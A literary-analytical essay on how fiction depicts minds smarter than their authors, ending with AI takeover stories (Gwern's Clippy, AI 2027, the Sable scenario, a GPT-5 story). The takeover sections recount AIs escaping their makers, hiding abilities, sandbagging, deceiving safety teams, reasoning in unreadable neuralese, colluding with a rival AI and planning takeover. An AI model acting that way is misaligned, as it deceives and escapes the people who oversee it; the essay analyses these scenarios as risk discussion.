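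Watson is less intelligent than Holmes, but Holmes explains the case to him in the end. The narrator of *Odd John*, a family friend who has known John since John was a baby, never gets an explanation. John's nickname for him is "Fido", as Ewing (2023) notes in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*. When the narrator announces that he will write John's biography, he defends himself with the proverb that a cat may look at a king, and John asks whether the cat can "really see the king".

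Fido, the narrator of Olaf Stapledon's novel *Odd John*, knows that John killed a policeman before he was ten, founded a colony of people like himself in the South Seas at eighteen, and at twenty-three outwitted six warships that six great powers had sent to seize him. But Fido can't work out why John laughs. John laughed through his tears when he scalded himself as a small child, and Fido is sure that he died laughing too. Fido believes that the laugh comes from some part of John's experience that he himself cannot see at all.

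Fido's visit to the colony shows the technique at its best. He had meant this to be the most detailed part of the book, but after several attempts he concludes that he can't describe the colony properly. The colonists hold all their serious discussions by telepathy, so he sits among them in silence. One evening two of them, Lo and Shahîn, perform a dance, and Fido writes it up as the story of two lovers overwhelmed by a catastrophe. When he shows Lo his account, she calls him an "old stupid" who has missed the point by making it a love story, and says that what he has written is both all right and all wrong.

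This works better than having Fido say that the dance baffled him. His interpretation is sensible and most readers will have accepted it, so they learn from Lo's answer that they were wrong too. Stapledon didn't need to know the right interpretation himself, but for the same reason, readers can't tell whether there is one. The scene would read the same if he had invented random gestures and given Lo the same answer.

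Stapledon does let John explain what the colonists were doing that night, but the result is much weaker, because John lists what they thought about without conveying the thoughts themselves. He says they had expanded their sense of "now" to cover hours and days, and narrowed it until they could distinguish the strokes of a gnat's wing. Some of them had glimpsed the minds of stars. He adds that there were other things he must not tell Fido.

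Stapledon is more convincing when he shows how the colonists feel. Shahîn's mate, Hsi Mei, goes violently mad while they are fishing, and a shark almost severs her leg. Shahîn nurses her for three weeks and lets nobody relieve him. When he concludes that she will never recover, he tells Fido that he must kill her, and does. He spends the rest of the day mending nets, talking about her easily, and sometimes singing. Fido is horrified and thinks he is on an island of monsters, while John says only that Shahîn knows best. An author can invent this without superhuman intelligence, because the colonists differ from us here in what they feel and value. Readers may still take such calm for a sign of deeper understanding.

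Ewing mentions another possible reading of Fido's failure, in which the colonists, who can cloud ordinary people's minds, are influencing him to write what John wants the next generation of superior people to know. Fido does say he hopes that someone of John's stature will be able to see through the book to John himself. If so, only ordinary readers would find gaps in the book. Stapledon could suggest this without writing the hidden content that a superior reader would find.

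### Inside the superior mind

The superior mind narrates Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991). Leon Greco, a hologram designer, is in a deep coma until doctors treat him with hormone K, a drug that repairs damaged neurons. The drug also makes him increasingly intelligent, which David's Book World describes as an unexpected side effect. His memory and perception improve, and he gains control over his bodily functions. Rec League, a site where readers share recommendations, adds that he begins to see gestalts, or whole patterns at once, and invents a language to think in. He escapes the government agents pursuing him. Then, according to a post on a Bowdoin College course website, another patient with the same powers contacts him, and the two fight.

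Chiang raises Leon's intelligence gradually, much as van Vogt did with the hero of *Slan*. The early gains are easy to write, because anyone can imagine remembering every page they have read. In his notes on the story, Chiang wrote that he had wondered where improvements like a better memory turn into a fundamentally different way of thinking. That point is roughly where Vinge drew the line between weak and strong superhumanity. As Leon approaches it, he tells us less about what he thinks and more about what thinking is like. For example, he has to describe his new language in English.

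At the climax, Leon's rival destroys him with a single word. Chiang prints the word, which is the story's title, but it works only because of patterns the rival has secretly planted in Leon's memory. Understanding how those patterns fit together kills Leon. The reader knows the word and its effect but could never reconstruct how it works. As a human author, Chiang had to find a way for one superhuman mind to defeat another. Some readers complain that Leon falls for an obvious ploy, which doesn't fit with superintelligence. Others think the story follows familiar dramatic patterns on purpose.

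The view from inside conveys the excitement of a growing mind better than Fido could, but the reader has to take Leon's word that he is so intelligent. A man who had taken a drug and wrongly believed that he understood everything might write much the same sentences. For much of the story, readers can wonder whether Leon is simply becoming paranoid. Events outside his head, such as his escapes and the arrival of an equally able opponent, reassure them, so Chiang too relies on results.

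In TIME's *Ted Chiang*, Chiang calls a computer that makes itself superintelligent "a really interesting story idea", but he objects when people talk about it as something that will actually happen.

### A lecture to slower listeners

In *Golem XIV*, Lem lets a superintelligent computer speak at length. The book consists of a foreword dated 2027, two of the computer's lectures to human audiences, and an afterword dated 2047 by a scientist at MIT. Golem was meant for military use but has turned to philosophy. It has paused its own development for a while so that it can still talk to people.

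The lecture form explains why readers can understand Golem, a mind so far above their own. A physicist talking to a class of seven-year-olds uses words they know, and nobody concludes that those are the only words she knows. Lem can therefore write the lectures in his own best prose, and readers will assume that Golem is simplifying.

Golem's lectures largely express Lem's own views. In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem says that many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man are his own, expressed "with more emphasis and pathos". Lem.pl's *Votum separatum* describes the lectures as a collection of key ideas from his essays and fiction. An essayist who tells readers that their species is an accident has to persuade them as an equal, but the same claim from Golem sounds like a report from someone who can see the whole species from outside.

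Lem gave Golem some opinions he rejected, including the view that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant. So Golem, like Stapledon's colonists, differs from its author in values, which is much easier to write than a difference in ability. Lem also says he concluded while writing the lecture that a brain can exist without a personality. Golem tells its audience that simulating a particular character would constrain its mind. Its lack of a personality sets it apart from almost every other character in fiction and frees Lem from having to give it motives. But characters who want things drive most plots, and *Golem XIV* has hardly any plot.

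When Golem has to do something beyond Lem's abilities, Lem leaves out how it is done, as Banks did. Marginal Revolution's *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?* (2026) quotes a passage in which Golem takes an interest in people whose talents cross several disciplines, and has correctly predicted what some unknown young scientists would achieve. After a brief exchange, it tells a 22-year-old doctoral student, "You will become a computer", which apparently means that he will become somebody. Lem doesn't explain how Golem knows this. By 2047 both computers have somehow left the physical world, and the scientist who writes the afterword can only speculate about where they went.

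A reader who finds a weak argument in one of the lectures cannot tell whether Golem was simplifying or Lem made a mistake.

### Humanity as the faster mind

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* puts the reader on the side of the smarter minds. It is set in a world like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern. Over decades, scientists work out that they are receiving a series of pictures, ten years apart, from another universe. Much later they realise that their own universe is a simulation running on a computer there, and that the beings who built it are slow and not very bright.

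The people in the simulation hide how clever they are, win the aliens' trust, and become able to act in the outside world. This takes them half a billion years, which is only three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything. Humanity is therefore about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, so the ten years of work between one picture and the next last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens.

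Readers can follow the humans' reasoning throughout the early part of the story because it's ordinary, patient science. For example, the researchers worry that they have fitted their theories too closely to the data, so they occasionally show the first 32 rows of a picture to brilliant students who have never seen it and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Most stories about a captive superintelligence are told from the captors' side, where its success looks like magic. Here the reader watches the work being done and sees why the captors couldn't have noticed it.

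To do this, Yudkowsky had to make the superior party human. His people are cleverer than we are on average, but their main advantage is having more time, so the story portrays something close to weak superhumanity. He also chose how dull the aliens would be and composed a message that people could decode. He needed a restriction much like Vinge's Zones, so the hardware melts whenever anyone in the story tries to build a powerful AI. Yudkowsky admits in an aside that he added this to keep flesh-and-blood people in the story.

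Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using the evidence of his senses efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. The story makes this easier to imagine but can't show that it's true, because Yudkowsky decides when its physicists succeed. The abstract of Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024), an animated adaptation, gives a different lesson, that superintelligences could have strategic advantages even under tight constraints.

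### If the author had a transcript

A technique makes up for what the author can't invent, rather than for the reader's limits, if the author would no longer need it after a real superintelligence gave them an accurate record of its thoughts.

Banks could now print the rules and moves of Azad, and Chiang could replace Leon's descriptions of his insights with the insights themselves. Both left these out because they couldn't supply them. Some readers might follow the new material after enough study, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's ideas, and would no longer have to take the author's word that the character is brilliant.

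Even if Stapledon could follow his colonists' thoughts, he would still need Fido. If those thoughts are beyond human understanding, printing them wouldn't help readers, who need a narrator at their own level to report what he observes. Lem would still need the lectures, because even a real Golem, which would presumably give better ones, would have to simplify its thoughts for an audience. Both techniques therefore deal with the reader's limits. In the books as written, they also make up for the author's, since Stapledon could leave the dance unexplained and Lem could use his own philosophy.

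The rest of Vinge's advice avoids both limits, because the author never has to show the best thoughts of a mind that is offstage, very young, disguised or senile. His Zones apply the same approach to a whole galaxy. Yudkowsky avoids both limits by making the mind faster, which authors can imitate by taking more time and readers can follow.

Nobody here has managed to put a strongly superhuman mind at the centre of a plot and show its plan step by step.

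## What do takeover stories do once their AI is smarter than its authors?

The AI in a takeover story usually starts out no better than its authors at most things, so they can portray it. It then improves until it surpasses them, much as Campbell's superhuman child grows beyond what the writer can portray. Other kinds of story can end there, but a takeover story has to continue until the AI takes over.

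Three stories from the 2020s show what authors do once their AI is smarter than they are. *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, follows a single AI through the month after its training begins. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, presents a scenario with dates as a forecast. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spends three chapters on the story of an AI called Sable.

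### Clippy's first month

Gwern wanted to help readers imagine a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within days or weeks. He used only the kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about, and attached an annotated bibliography. His section headings give the time elapsed, from "1 Second" to "1 Century".

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment, which trains a program called HQU on a huge range of tasks, and goes out for the evening. During the night HQU realises that it is an agent in a world and that its training rewards it for certain results. Its training texts include an old dialogue with Clippy, an evil AI that wants to make paperclips, and HQU begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It copies itself out of the company, obtains money and computers, and spreads across the internet. It trains a much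 more capable successor, Clippy2, and within a month machines control the Earth.

In the early sections, Gwern shows HQU's reasoning in enough detail for a reader to check it. HQU gives itself a 0.001% chance of being Clippy. If it is Clippy, it could seize the computers that set its reward and earn more than ever, so even a tiny chance is worth acting on. It starts to make slightly more Clippy-like choices, then counts them as evidence, since Clippy would be more likely to make them. Its estimate climbs to 0.1% and keeps rising by one unit of log odds an hour. If Gwern means natural logarithms, HQU would think it was probably Clippy about seven hours later. The argument is circular, and Gwern calls the idea "delusional", but it is easy to follow.

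Once free, Clippy has to decide how fast to move without knowing whether anyone has noticed its escape. It would do best to hide and work slowly for years if nobody has, but it must hurry if somebody has, because it has only one copy. Clippy thinks it is probably safe, but it can't be sure and the rewards are enormous, so it hurries. Gwern calls this the biggest mistake it will ever make. The reader already knows that nobody has noticed, because Gwern reports in brackets that the researcher is still asleep. Gwern can show a very capable mind making an understandable mistake because he gives Clippy less information than the reader.

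The researcher also plays the part that Fido played for Stapledon. On Sunday he is pleased that a conference has accepted his paper. On Monday he is too angry to work, because people online disagree with him about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal. He doesn't know that Clippy is stirring up such quarrels to keep people like him busy. Gwern doesn't mention him after Monday, and no ordinary person appears for more than a sentence or two in the rest of the story.

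For part of the week, Gwern measures Clippy's progress in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. He supposes that ten times as much computing power is worth about 200 points, which raises an even chance of winning to about 76%. Clippy buys a hundredfold increase, worth 400 points, which raises the chance to 91%. Past a 10,000-fold increase, Gwern writes, Elo points "cease to be meaningful units". The reader is in the position of someone watching Stockfish, except that Gwern chose Clippy's rating instead of calculating it from games, which is how Stockfish got its rating.

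With Clippy2, the story's AI becomes smarter than its author. Gwern writes that it equals the best human brains at almost everything and exceeds them at most things. He again conveys this by comparing computing power. The original experiment used the equivalent of about 33,000 ordinary devices for a day, while Clippy can spare half a billion devices for a week, or roughly 100,000 times as much computing. Clippy2 is also 1,000 times as large as its predecessor, and Gwern calls it "7× smarter" because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows what being seven times smarter would mean, and his quotation marks suggest that he doesn't claim to know either.

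Clippy2 looks down on its predecessor for being unable to explain why the Collatz conjecture is obviously true, but Gwern doesn't include an explanation in the story. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

He treats the takeover in the same way. Just as Clippy2 turns to the problem of humanity, he inserts a long list of sensible things that people are supposed to do and don't. He follows it with a mock-academic argument that Clippy2 can't really think, plan or want anything, which ends "(The deaths, however, are real.)" The section for the first month is only about 130 words long. Clippy "already knows what needs to be done, and does it". It then considers whether it might have rivals among the stars, decides that it probably doesn't,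 and acts on the small chance that it does, using the same argument it used when it was HQU. The last three headings, for a year, a decade and a century, have nothing under them.

The bibliography supports some parts of the story better than others. One reader, who knew most of the ideas and had read many of the papers, still couldn't work out how HQU was built. For example, if HQU's picture of the world came from a single trial in a vast series, the program should have discarded it when the trial ended. The reader also asked why the story says that HQU "groks" a set of tasks. Researchers use that word for a network that memorises its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule. The plot needs a sudden gain in ability, but not this particular kind, so the reference seemed unnecessary. The reader also wondered why slightly less advanced programs had not already taken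 over the world.

These objections concern how HQU learns, the part of the story that papers from 2022 could best support. Gwern could use those papers to estimate how a larger network's test scores were likely to improve, but not to predict what Clippy2 would come up with.

### The stronger chess player

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, over five years as it uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and its goals differ from those of its makers. OpenBrain's safety team finds strong but inconclusive evidence of the difference in goals, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and Agent-5 gradually wins the trust of the company, the government and the public. In 2029, Agent-5 makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart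 under cover of a peace treaty. Their joint successor kills almost everyone in 2030. In an alternative ending, the committee slows development and humans stay in control.

*AI 2027* has a heading for every month of 2027 but only one for each year after that, even though its AIs keep getting faster. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human speed, so that month's heading covers about four years of their time. For 2028, *AI 2027* assumes 200 times human speed, so a single heading covers about two centuries. According to a note, Agent-5's collective could see institutions rise and fall within it over six months and could go through many scientific revolutions. The story doesn't describe any of them. It reports that "a century has passed" and returns to what humans can see.

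*AI 2027* acknowledges that its forecast is less certain after 2026. Until then, the authors could mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research, and they think the progress from a competent research engineer to an AI better than all humans at everything could easily be five times faster or slower than in the story. Just before the two endings, in a box headed "Our uncertainty continues to increase", they write that guessing the strategy of such systems is like predicting the chess moves of "a player who is much better than us". This is Vinge's Principle, and they had already called their task "impossible".

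Under Vingean uncertainty, *AI 2027* could have said only that Agent-5 is far more capable than its opponents and therefore wins. Its writers considered this but decided that the project would lose much of its value. Having to be concrete had taught them more about the strategic situation than discussions usually do. *AI 2027* explains that they wrote the scenario one period at a time, repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next", and that when they reached the end, they threw it away and wrote it again. They also held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

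This is borrowing on a large scale, and it probably removed many mistakes, but everyone the authors borrowed from was human. A player in a tabletop exercise can give them a move they missed, but not one that no human would find.

AI 2027 gives its superintelligent AI, Agent-5, a political campaign that a human can write and follow. Its authors deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk any human into anything, because they aren't sure that it could. Agent-5 does "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", helped by its speed and the excellence of its advice. The authors think the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they take this as a sign that the story underestimates the danger.

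AI 2027 conveys Agent-5's superiority through comparisons. In AI research, a single copy is twice as far above the best human genius as that genius is above a typical OpenBrain scientist. People who talk to it realise very quickly that it is "on a completely different level", but the story quotes none of these conversations. AI 2027 also uses intermediate minds, as Lem did with Golem and Honest Annie. Humans can't read Agent-3's thoughts, and Agent-3 finds Agent-4's just as alien. In 2028 only the Chinese AI understands what Agent-5 is up to, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position.

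*AI 2027* gives a technical reason why nobody can read these thoughts. Today's language models mostly reason by writing words, and a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). From Agent-3 onwards, OpenBrain's models instead pass themselves long lists of numbers, called "neuralese", that can carry over 1,000 times as much. Neuralese is a real research idea, and *AI 2027* argues that companies will adopt it by 2027. It is also convenient for the storytellers, because a mind that doesn't think in words gives them nothing to transcribe. When OpenBrain's staff ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it pretends that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. A note in *AI 2027* adds that some of it really is, but neither the staff nor the reader can tell which parts.

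When the story does show Agent-5 weighing a decision, the AI reasons like a cautious politician. It thinks an open coup might already succeed at the end of 2027, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to work through existing institutions. According to the notes, it would lose only a tiny fraction of the universe it hopes to settle if it waited a few years, but it could lose everything in a failed coup.

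Clippy also faces enormous stakes but draws the opposite conclusion. Their situations partly explain the difference, because Clippy has one copy and fears that someone is already hunting it, while Agent-5 has 400,000 copies and its owners' trust. Both arguments are easy to follow and seem reasonable, but the reader can't tell from either what a real superintelligence would decide, or whether it would think about the choice in these terms.

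AI 2027 hardly tries to imagine the designs in its robot economy of 2028, and instead looks for limits on growth. A car factory in Shanghai makes about 750,000 vehicles a year, weighing some 1.5 million tons, and AI 2027 estimates that the factory itself weighs well under a million. Factories can therefore already produce their own weight in less than a year. Some insects and plants double in weeks and bacteria in hours, so much faster growth is physically possible. In the story, the economy speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude. If the present economy doubles every 20 years, that means doubling in about seven and a half months. Like the forecast that Stockfish will win, this one estimates a result without the steps. It is less secure, because nobody has watched a robot economy grow, and AI 2027 compares the task to the inventors of the steam engine guessing at the output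 of a modern car plant.

Some of the authors' choices had more to do with writing than with forecasting. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the team credits him with "the fun parts". In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". The hopeful ending was harder to write than the catastrophic one, because they had to get from a bad starting position to a good outcome. In that ending, OpenBrain returns to an older model and removes the neuralese, so that humans can read what the AI is thinking.

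### Sable takes the slow route

A company called Galvanic trains Sable and sets it to work on mathematical problems. During one long run, it learns to think in ways its makers didn't plan for, and one of their safeguards fails to detect this. Sable hides what it can do, escapes and builds resources. A pandemic follows. Sable later becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies out. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book describes this part as a specific science fiction story, with suitable caveats that it is only an example.

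Yudkowsky, whose wording of Vinge's Law is the usual one, faces the problem it describes when he writes about Sable. He and Soares show much of Sable's thinking by its quantity. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document by AI in Context, quotes passages in which Sable thinks 100 thoughts a second on each of 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, which makes over a trillion thoughts. If each were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need 14,000 years to get through them. Each thought may be worth far more than a word, since it is a list of 16,384 numbers.

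These figures alone would describe weak superhumanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares want more. They write that Sable accumulates so many thoughts about how to think that it ends up with something like a different language, as different from its old one as science is from folk theory. But when Sable makes a decision that matters to the plot, they explain it in ordinary English. Chiang has the same difficulty showing the language that Leon invents.

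One of these decisions solves a problem for the authors. Sable's tasks include the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Sable could prove it, but this would attract attention, so it solves a few easier problems instead. A novelist who claimed that a character had proved the hypothesis would have to avoid showing the proof. Here the plot gives a reason for there being no proof, and the omission shows that Sable is cunning. This is a form of the disguise that Vinge recommended, and again the reader has to take the authors' word for the ability Sable is hiding.

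In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they chose the story's setup because it is "plausible and easy to write". They are unsure when such events might happen, but they set the story as early as possible because a later start would have required them to invent years of technology that would distract readers and probably turn out wrong.

They expect the real future to be full of odd details that would seem implausible in a story. To describe social media and obesity to someone in 1925, you would have to explain many connected inventions and change how your listener saw the world. So they call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They also think Sable had many routes to the same end and that they picked one arbitrarily. Ten or a hundred stories would have made this clearer, but they had no room for them. If a reader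 isn't persuaded by this one, they answer that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

That answer relies on the distinction between path and endpoint. It would be unfair to reject the endpoint because one path to it looks unlikely, since any detailed path is unlikely. But if the story's details could all be wrong without harming the argument, the story can't add much support for the endpoint.

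The pace was also chosen for the reader's sake. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* describes the story as "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. According to the piece, it is entirely plausible that Sable would then have easily become a superintelligence, and the story could have jumped from the opening of Chapter 7 to Chapter 9. The story moves more slowly because going too fast would have felt less plausible, even though real history sometimes moves that fast, as when people woke up on 6 August 1945 to learn that an atomic bomb existed.

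So by their own account, most of what happens between those two points is there because readers can follow it. During that stretch, Sable is free and very capable but still has to use means that humans understand. The busy week in Gwern's story and the months in *AI 2027* also give readers events they can follow. All three stories give much more detail about the time before the AI is far beyond us than about the time after.

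### One AI and its opponents

Yudkowsky and Soares also simplified their story by making Sable smarter than every other AI in it. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* gives two reasons. The first is that they think this is realistic. AlphaGo and ChatGPT each had no equal when they appeared, and systems that look similar can behave very differently. For example, if each neutron in a nuclear reaction produces 0.98 new ones, only about 13% of the original number remain after 100 generations. If each produces 1.02, there are about seven times as many as at the start. They suspect that a similar threshold separates today's AIs from ones that could develop their own technology, and that one AI will cross it before the others.

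They also use a single AI because it is easier to write. A story with several would fill up with factions and their internal politics. They doubt that the number of AIs matters much to the later stages, because a group could push humanity aside as well as one could.

One critic who went through the plot of Gwern's story step by step complained that Clippy lives in a world with only one serious actor. If a general-purpose program could find easy money, the critic argued, programs built for that purpose should already have taken it. Others replied that general systems have often beaten specialised ones, and that a new system only has to be a little better than its rivals for a short time. Gwern does include a rival, a government system called LevAIthan, whose cautious makers restrict it by having people check its work. After most of a day, it concludes "push the big red button now, you monkeys".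 The managers who read this have no authority to push any button, so they run the system again to make sure, and Clippy destroys it while they wait. The scene is a good joke about how slowly humans follow a faster mind, and it also removes the only opponent that understood Clippy.

The two strong AIs in *AI 2027* reach an agreement. Neither that story nor Gwern's includes a long contest between superhuman minds, which would have required inventing good moves for both sides.

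A takeover story in which the AI's makers are fools invites the complaint Hallquist made about Harry Potter, that his escape depended on Voldemort's stupidity. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore made Galvanic fairly careful, with AI supervisors and traps for misbehaviour. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they explain that this was "to provide a challenge to Sable", and that they expect the most reckless real companies to be worse. The committee in *AI 2027* hears both sides before it votes, and the evidence is ambiguous. Opponents like these make the AI's success more convincing than an easy win would. The success is still stipulated, because the authors decided how well each safeguard would work.

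### Sable in plain English

The channel AI in Context later retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video that also had to cover the book's main arguments. It published a list of eight key changes, citing simplicity as a reason for seven and likeness to current AI systems for six. The video's Sable thinks in words and has no humanlike long-term memory. It runs as many separate copies, while the book's Sable is one mind spread over all the chips, something like "200,000 brains sharing memories".

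AI in Context uses the list to argue that the danger doesn't depend on anyone inventing a new kind of AI, because more capable versions of existing systems might be enough. It doesn't mean the list as a criticism of the book. But the changes also make Sable more like its human audience. The video drops Sable's new ways of thinking and its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which are the book's clearest signs that Sable is better in kind than a human. The video's Sable is closer to weak superhumanity. It amounts to a great many fast workers who think in English, so a scriptwriter can put its thoughts on the screen.

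The retelling also disagrees with *AI 2027* about how much it helps if an AI thinks in words. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the whole story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In AI in Context's version, Sable thinks in words and disaster follows anyway. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone reads the words in time and whether the words reflect what the AI is really doing. Neither story can settle these questions, because the storytellers chose the answers.

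### A story by GPT-5

In 2025 a user gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a simple prompt for a short story about the singularity, then polished its only answer line by line. By a rough comparison of the two versions, the editing changed between 12% and 20% of the text and left the AI character's lines almost untouched. That character is also called Sable, but the story has nothing else in common with the book's.

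The narrator is an engineer on the night shift at a data centre in March 2026. He notices an unknown program on the company's machines, and it opens a chat window and says hello. The program, Sable, has been trading in the markets to pay for computing time and wants "to go faster". The company appoints four people to deal with it. Over the following month ambulances arrive sooner, and the wait to see a cancer specialist at one hospital falls from four months to three weeks. Sable keeps asking for more computing power and the company keeps agreeing. At the end the narrator asks it to stay, and it stays because, "for now", it wants to.

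It is debatable whether this is a takeover story, since the humans agree to nearly everything and nobody dies. But Sable has told them that it won't always obey and that the world can't go back to how it was the week before. One reader ranked the story above Gwern's and *AI 2027* as an account of AI takeover.

When Sable says something meant to be beyond us, GPT-5 uses the same methods as human authors. The narrator is intelligent but often doesn't understand what he is looking at, such as comments in a language that Sable seems to have invented. Sable writes a paper on a new membrane for removing salt from seawater, which the narrator admits he can't judge. It also writes a tax code short enough to tattoo on someone's back, but the code is only praised in the story, not quoted. Sable says it sounds "like wind over sand" when it isn't trying to keep people calm.

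At one point Sable says it is buying repair parts that Seville will need in two weeks, because a warehouse manager there will eat a bad oyster and stay at home. A human author could have written this seemingly astonishing prediction in a minute, because the story never explains how Sable could know about the oyster and never mentions it again.

GPT-5 had presumably learned from many human stories about AI, which would explain why its story uses the same tricks. Readers who liked the story praised its phrasing and the character of Sable. Another reader found it predictable and "averaged out". These comments were about how the story was written, so they are weak evidence about whether GPT-5 could devise a better plan than a human novelist. The prompt had asked only for a story, so GPT-5 wasn't trying to devise such a plan.

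Vinge's Law applies to any author, so GPT-5 shouldn't be able to write a character significantly smarter than itself, though a more capable model could. A superintelligence writing a takeover story wouldn't have this limit, because it could give its own thoughts to the AI in the story. It could write out the reasoning that Gwern skips between one sentence and the next.

A superintelligent author would still be limited by what human readers can understand. Readers could learn something new from a plan that was hard to find but understandable once explained. But if the plan relied on ideas beyond human understanding, the superintelligence would need simplified lectures like Golem's or a narrator like the night-shift engineer, and its story might end up much like GPT-5's.

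If an AI wrote the story, readers would still have no way to check whether the plan would work, and the AI could declare it a success as easily as a human author could. The AI might also have its own reasons for telling the story in a particular way.

The table compares how the four written stories handle a mind beyond their authors.

| Technique | Gwern | *AI 2027* | The Sable chapters | GPT-5's story |
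|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer who can't follow | The MoogleBook researcher, until Monday | OpenBrain's staff | Galvanic's staff | The narrator |
| Thoughts put into plain words | HQU's and Clippy's choices | Agent-5's broad strategy | Sable's reasons for hiding | None, only speech |
| Quantities in place of thoughts | Computing power and Elo points | Number of copies and their speed | A trillion thoughts in sixteen hours | Hardly any |
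| Feat without the method | Understanding the Collatz conjecture | Extremely compelling advice | The Riemann hypothesis, deliberately left unproved | The membrane and the tax code |
| Handling of time | A detailed week, then blank headings | Months, then whole years | A slow middle stretch before superintelligence | Stops while Sable is still cooperating |

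## Does the limit make takeover stories understate or overstate the danger?

A human author can only give a fictional superintelligence plans that a human could think of. A real superintelligence could use the same plan or find a better one, so takeover stories may understate the danger. But they may also overstate it, because the author decides that the plan works, when in reality it might have failed.

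### The author's plan as a lower bound

In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that takeover stories understate the danger. He outlined one way a superintelligence could kill everyone and treated it as a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least that well. It would be a strange coincidence if the best plan he could think of were also the best one available to a far smarter mind.

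Suppose the best plan any human has devised would succeed 60% of the time. A superintelligence that knows this plan can choose it, so its chance of success is at least 60%. If it thinks of a plan that would succeed 90% of the time, it will choose that one instead. Having more options can't hurt a planner that compares them correctly. The argument doesn't require us to know what the better plan is, so it is compatible with Vinge's Principle.

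This argument assumes that the AI can think of everything a human can. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an online essay, gives a counterexample from chess. In one position, White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A beginner can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning until it searches far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress. Yet Stockfish's rating is over 800 points above the highest any human has achieved, so it hardly ever loses a game because of this weakness. The essay concludes that an AI could lack some human abilities and still defeat us. Similarly, a superintelligence might miss a plan that a human found, though it would be rash to count on this.

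A published plan also warns the people it would be used against. If they block it, the AI needs another plan, and the published one no longer provides a lower bound on the danger.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest other ways their takeover story could have started. Progress might stall for a decade until someone finds a better algorithm. Or AI might spread gradually through the economy while people patch each problem, until one ordinary day the AIs could push humanity aside if they worked together. They call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", meaning only that the real future would be stranger. This is different from the lower-bound argument, because a stranger future could be either more or less dangerous than the story.

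Having many routes helps the AI only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose it has ten routes, each with a 20% chance of success, and can try them one after another. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one route works is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). But if every route depends on the AI going unnoticed, and there is only a 20% chance of that, the chance that at least one works is still 20%.

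### When the author decides what works

A lower bound is only as high as the plan's real chance of success, which we can't learn from a story. Nadia's plan in the signal box worked in the novel, but an AI that relied on it in reality would be sure of only a 24% chance of succeeding.

Takeover plans usually have more steps. Suppose an author writes a plan with eight steps, each of which would work 80% of the time in reality if the earlier ones had worked. The whole plan would succeed about 17% of the time (0.8^8), but in the story it succeeds. A real superintelligence wouldn't give up when a step failed, though. The table shows how much it would gain by working around some of the failures.

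| Failures the AI can get around | Chance that each step works | Chance that all eight work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 17% |
| Half | 90% | 43% |
| 19 in 20 | 99% | 92% |

In this example, the author made the AI less resourceful than a real one would be, which understates the danger, and also much luckier, which overstates it. If the real AI could overcome half of its failures, a reader who took the story's outcome as certain would overestimate the danger by more than a factor of two, but if it could overcome 19 in 20, the reader would be nearly right. The reader can't tell which is true, because every step in the story works.

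A story in which the AI wins can understate only how easily the AI would win, how soon, or from how weak a position. It can't understate the AI's chance of winning, because the author has already made victory certain.

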